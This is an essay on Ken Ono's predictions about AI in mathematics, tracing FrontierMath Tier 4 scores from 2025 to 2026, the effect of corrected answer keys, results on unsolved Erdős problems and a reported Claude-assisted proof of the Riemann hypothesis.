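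Later test runs suggest that there is a pattern in which problems AI finds hard. Before OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro took Tier 4, earlier models had together solved 13 of the 48 private problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 but only 4 of the other 35, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. So if one model can solve a problem, a stronger one usually can too. A single attempt is much weaker evidence of what a model can solve. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice, and it solved six problems each time, but only four of them were the same. GPT-5.4 solved Naskręcki's problem, the one with the 13-page solution, in only one of ten extra runs by Epoch AI.

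### Recall, guesswork and the last few percent

Ono thought AI struggled with "the creative bits", the leaps beyond the existing literature. He didn't think it struggled with recall, and he doubted that he could ask a question that a model would fail to place in the right area of mathematics.

When a test checks only a single final answer, the score doesn't show whether a model relied on recall or made a creative leap. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently used an obscure preprint as a shortcut on one problem, and it earned the same point as it would have for an original argument. Epoch AI doesn't regard this as cheating, since the problems are secret and it allows models to look up papers.

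Ono also blurred the distinction. After seeing what the models could do, he wondered whether some of his own insights were just connections that form once a person has absorbed enough. He still considered that creative, but "a different kind of creativity than I thought". If he is right, a model trained on a vast amount of text should also be good at some creative work.

For this reason, Ono defends hallucination, the common term for a model's confident false statements. He said that pure mathematicians at their best are hallucinating too, "and from time to time, we're right". He estimated that perhaps nine guesses in ten are dumb, but a dumb guess at least rules out a path. The important skill is recognizing which guesses are false, and he said AI "isn't always great at that".

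Tier 4 measures part of that skill. A model can guess freely in its working, but it has to settle on one answer, so it must discard most of its false guesses to score well. However, a wrong answer is scored no worse than a blank one, so a model can submit a number even when it has no confidence in it. The score therefore doesn't show whether a model can detect its own errors, which is what a mathematician relying on it would most want to know. The transcripts give better evidence of this. In the discussion under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a commenter who was analyzing them wrote that a model with more resources did "a pretty good job" of catching its own errors and backtracking. The weakness may therefore depend partly on how long a model gets to think.

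Ono told Physics Today that a model can't look up the final 3 to 5 percent of the work on a theorem. Tier 4 is strict about this part because it gives no partial credit. A model that finds the right papers and sets up the right argument but gets the last calculation wrong scores the same as one that understood nothing. Ono had elegant new arguments in mind as well as hard calculations, though, and Tier 4 gives no points for elegance. People have to judge the arguments themselves. For a 2026 test of AI-written proofs that Scientific American covered, expert graders met at Harvard for two days, and the final scores still depended a little on which flaws they considered minor.

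No test of this kind can assess Ono's last distinction, between solving a problem and posing a good one, because the test supplies the problem.

### Tier 4 scores since 2025

Ono said of Tier 4, "I hope the score is zero for quite some time." His actual forecast came when he asked himself whether it would still be zero by 2030 and replied, "I doubt that very much."

The hope had failed by 16 July 2025, about two weeks after Epoch AI completed the tier. That day, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that o4-mini had the best score, with three of the 48 private problems solved (6.3 percent). Participants in Berkeley had earned prizes for writing problems that the same model could not solve.

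The forecast was correct but easily met. The best score passed 85 percent within about a year, three and a half years before 2030. Most of the scores below come from Epoch AI's tests. The April 2026 score is from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). The June score is from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, which cites Epoch AI, and the last score is from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The revised set has 41 private problems.

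| Date | Model | Score | Problems solved | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6% | 3 of 48 | original |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 | original |
| By January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 15 of 48 | original |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 | original |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 40% | 19 of 48 | original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 36 of 41 | revised |
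| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 40 of 41 | revised |

OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" Tier 4. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. With one private problem left, a better model than Astra could gain only one more point. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI called it the "end of one era, start of another" in a comment that OpenAI published with the launch.

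OpenAI's figure is somewhat flattering, since the company reports each model's best score at any effort setting and has long had the solutions to many of the problems. But Anthropic, which makes Claude Fable 5, has no access to those solutions, and Epoch AI tested that model itself. By Fable 5's score alone, Tier 4 was most of the way to saturation a year after the symposium.

Ono was more cautious about Tiers 1-3, saying that most of those problems were still too hard for AI and that "the jury is still out". That was accurate when the best models solved around 20 percent. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 89 percent on the revised version, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026).

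### How much the corrections added

The biggest jump in the table, from 40 to 88 percent, happened over about two months, during which Epoch AI also corrected the problems. OpenAI published GPT-5.5's scores on both versions, which helps separate the effect of the corrections from that of better models. GPT-5.5 got 35.4 percent on the original set in April and 72.5 percent on the revised set in July, a rise of 37 points with no change of model. The Decoder, again citing Epoch AI, puts its revised score at about 75 percent, so the rise isn't specific to OpenAI's testing.

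Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 by about 15 points on the revised set. The corrections therefore account for about 37 of the 52 points between GPT-5.5's old score and Fable 5's new one, or roughly 70 percent. The record rose by about 67 points between GPT-5.2 Pro and Astra, and the corrections account for a little over half of that. These shares are rough, because a weaker model would have gained less from the corrections than GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.5 Pro, which held the record in April, would be a better basis for comparison, but it isn't in OpenAI's July table.

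The number of problems removed and corrected helps explain the size of the rise. In April, GPT-5.5 solved 17 of 48. If it had failed all seven of the problems that Epoch AI later removed, dropping them would by itself raise its score to 17 of 41, or 41 percent. To reach 72.5 percent, it then needed about 12 more correct answers, which is also the number of problems Epoch AI had corrected.

GPT-5.5 probably solved most of those 12 problems, along with a few of the others on a luckier attempt. If so, the corrections added somewhat less than 37 points to its score. Solving all 12 would be suspiciously good, because it had solved only 17 of the 29 sound problems in April, assuming that all 19 faulty problems were private and that it failed them all.

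On the same assumption, a perfect model would have scored only about 60 percent on the original Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 38 percent, had therefore probably solved more than half of the problems anyone could solve, though going by the score alone, most of the tier seemed to remain.

### Why a faulty problem looks like a hard one

A problem with a wrong answer key looks hard because strong and weak models alike score zero on it. As models improve, such problems make up a larger share of their remaining failures.

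Running the test again doesn't reveal the mistake. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, a researcher drew ten problems at random from those GPT-5 had never solved and gave it 100 more attempts at each. It solved none of them, and the researcher concluded that there was no "gold mine" of problems GPT-5 would get right with more chances. That inference is sensible if the answer keys are right, but a wrong key would also make all 100 attempts fail. Epoch AI later found faults in 43 percent of the base set, and faulty problems would be more common among those that no model solves, so half of the ten may well have been faulty.

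A faulty problem can also be hard. Epoch AI corrected the misstated Tier 4 problem in January 2026 and retested every model that had scored over 10 percent on the tier. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it.

This matters for Ono's main claim. If some of the problems in Glazer's survey had wrong answer keys, a mathematician who said that a model should be able to solve them would have been right about the mathematics but had the prediction marked wrong. Ono didn't say which problems the survey used, so the size of the effect is unknown. But some of the difficulty that the participants failed to predict may have come from errors in the answer keys.

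### Whether AI can ask a good question

Ono said that AI can't generate good questions, by which he meant questions that drive a theory, not the follow-up questions that chatbots suggest at the end of an answer. He said it would be "really a profound moment" if an AI learned to ask them. In his account, these questions start with humility. A mathematician who can't solve the problem they care about looks for a "baby step" that might shed light on it, and there may be 30 such steps over 20 or 30 years. Because he thought people would always have to do this, he rated AI's likely effect on mathematical research at seven, "maybe eight", on a scale where ten meant researchers were obsolete.

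His own experience complicates the claim. That same night, o4-mini set itself a simpler version of his problem before it tackled the full one, which is a baby step on a very small scale. His work on formulas for primes also began with a pattern that a computer found. A person chose the goal in both cases, and in the second a person also had to see that the pattern was worth pursuing. In 2026 Ono told Physics Today that finding patterns humans can't spot was perhaps where AI had "hit its home runs" in science, and he mentioned Axplorer, which Axiom had released in March for this purpose. So he seems to believe that machines can supply the raw material for a question but that people have to judge its worth, which is easier to defend than his original claim.

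Most of the evidence from 2026 is about whether AI can answer questions that people have asked. When Epoch AI tried GPT-5.4 Pro on its Open Problems collection in March, the model solved none. It made some novel observations about one problem, but the problem's author had anticipated observations of that form and thought them relatively uninteresting. This is only one case, but it is closer to what Ono had in mind than any score, because an expert judged whether the model's ideas were worth pursuing.

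A larger test followed in September. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom picked 68 of Paul Erdős's unsolved problems, choosing ones he considered significant and difficult. Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra's total rose to five, at a cost of more than $220,000.

Astra's 98 percent on Tier 4 is thus a poor guide to its performance on unsolved problems. The Erdős test is also harder because the model has to write its proof in Lean and, in the main run, could spend only $300 per problem. Lean proofs can be very long. OpenAI's solution to one earlier Erdős problem took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

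Still, those five solutions give Ono less reason to take comfort in the last few percent of a proof. Nobody had a solution to any of the 68 problems in August 2026, so Astra couldn't have looked one up. OpenAI also announced that Astra had helped prove a new result in Ono's field, that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart. The previous bound, which Julia Stadlmann had recently proved, was 240.

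Epoch AI has written that even the most impressive AI results had so far applied known techniques, and that inventing a new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step forward. That is some support for Ono, but models could not choose what was worth working on in any of these tests, so his claim about questions remains mostly untested. By September, when he gave his warning to the Berkeley audience, he was no longer confident that mathematicians would never be obsolete.

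### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Epoch AI's interviewer asked Ono whether a human, a human with AI or an AI alone would prove it. Ono didn't choose, but said he would like to see a proof in his lifetime and that his "dream" was for AI to reveal a pattern that would help. He said that something short of a full proof would do if it was enough to establish the hypothesis's consequences. He estimated that mathematicians had written perhaps 1,000 papers in the previous 20 or 25 years whose results depended on the hypothesis being true. On whether AI could help in this way, he said, "I don't know, but maybe."

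Eighteen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted: "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis" (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

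This went well beyond what Ono had hoped for. He would have settled for something weaker than the hypothesis, but the hypothesis itself has been proved. Any result that depended only on its truth is now a theorem.

The way Alpöge and Claude found the proof fits Ono's ideas fairly well. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the search. Starting with an easier setting is the kind of baby step that Ono thought people would always have to supply. But only Alpöge has described how they divided the work, and he works for the company that makes Claude. Lean did what Ono said AI was bad at, because it rejects a false step however plausible it looks.

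Ono had hoped that AI would show mathematicians something about the primes that they could build on, but the proof has not yet provided that pattern. For now, they know that the hypothesis is true but have very little idea why. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".
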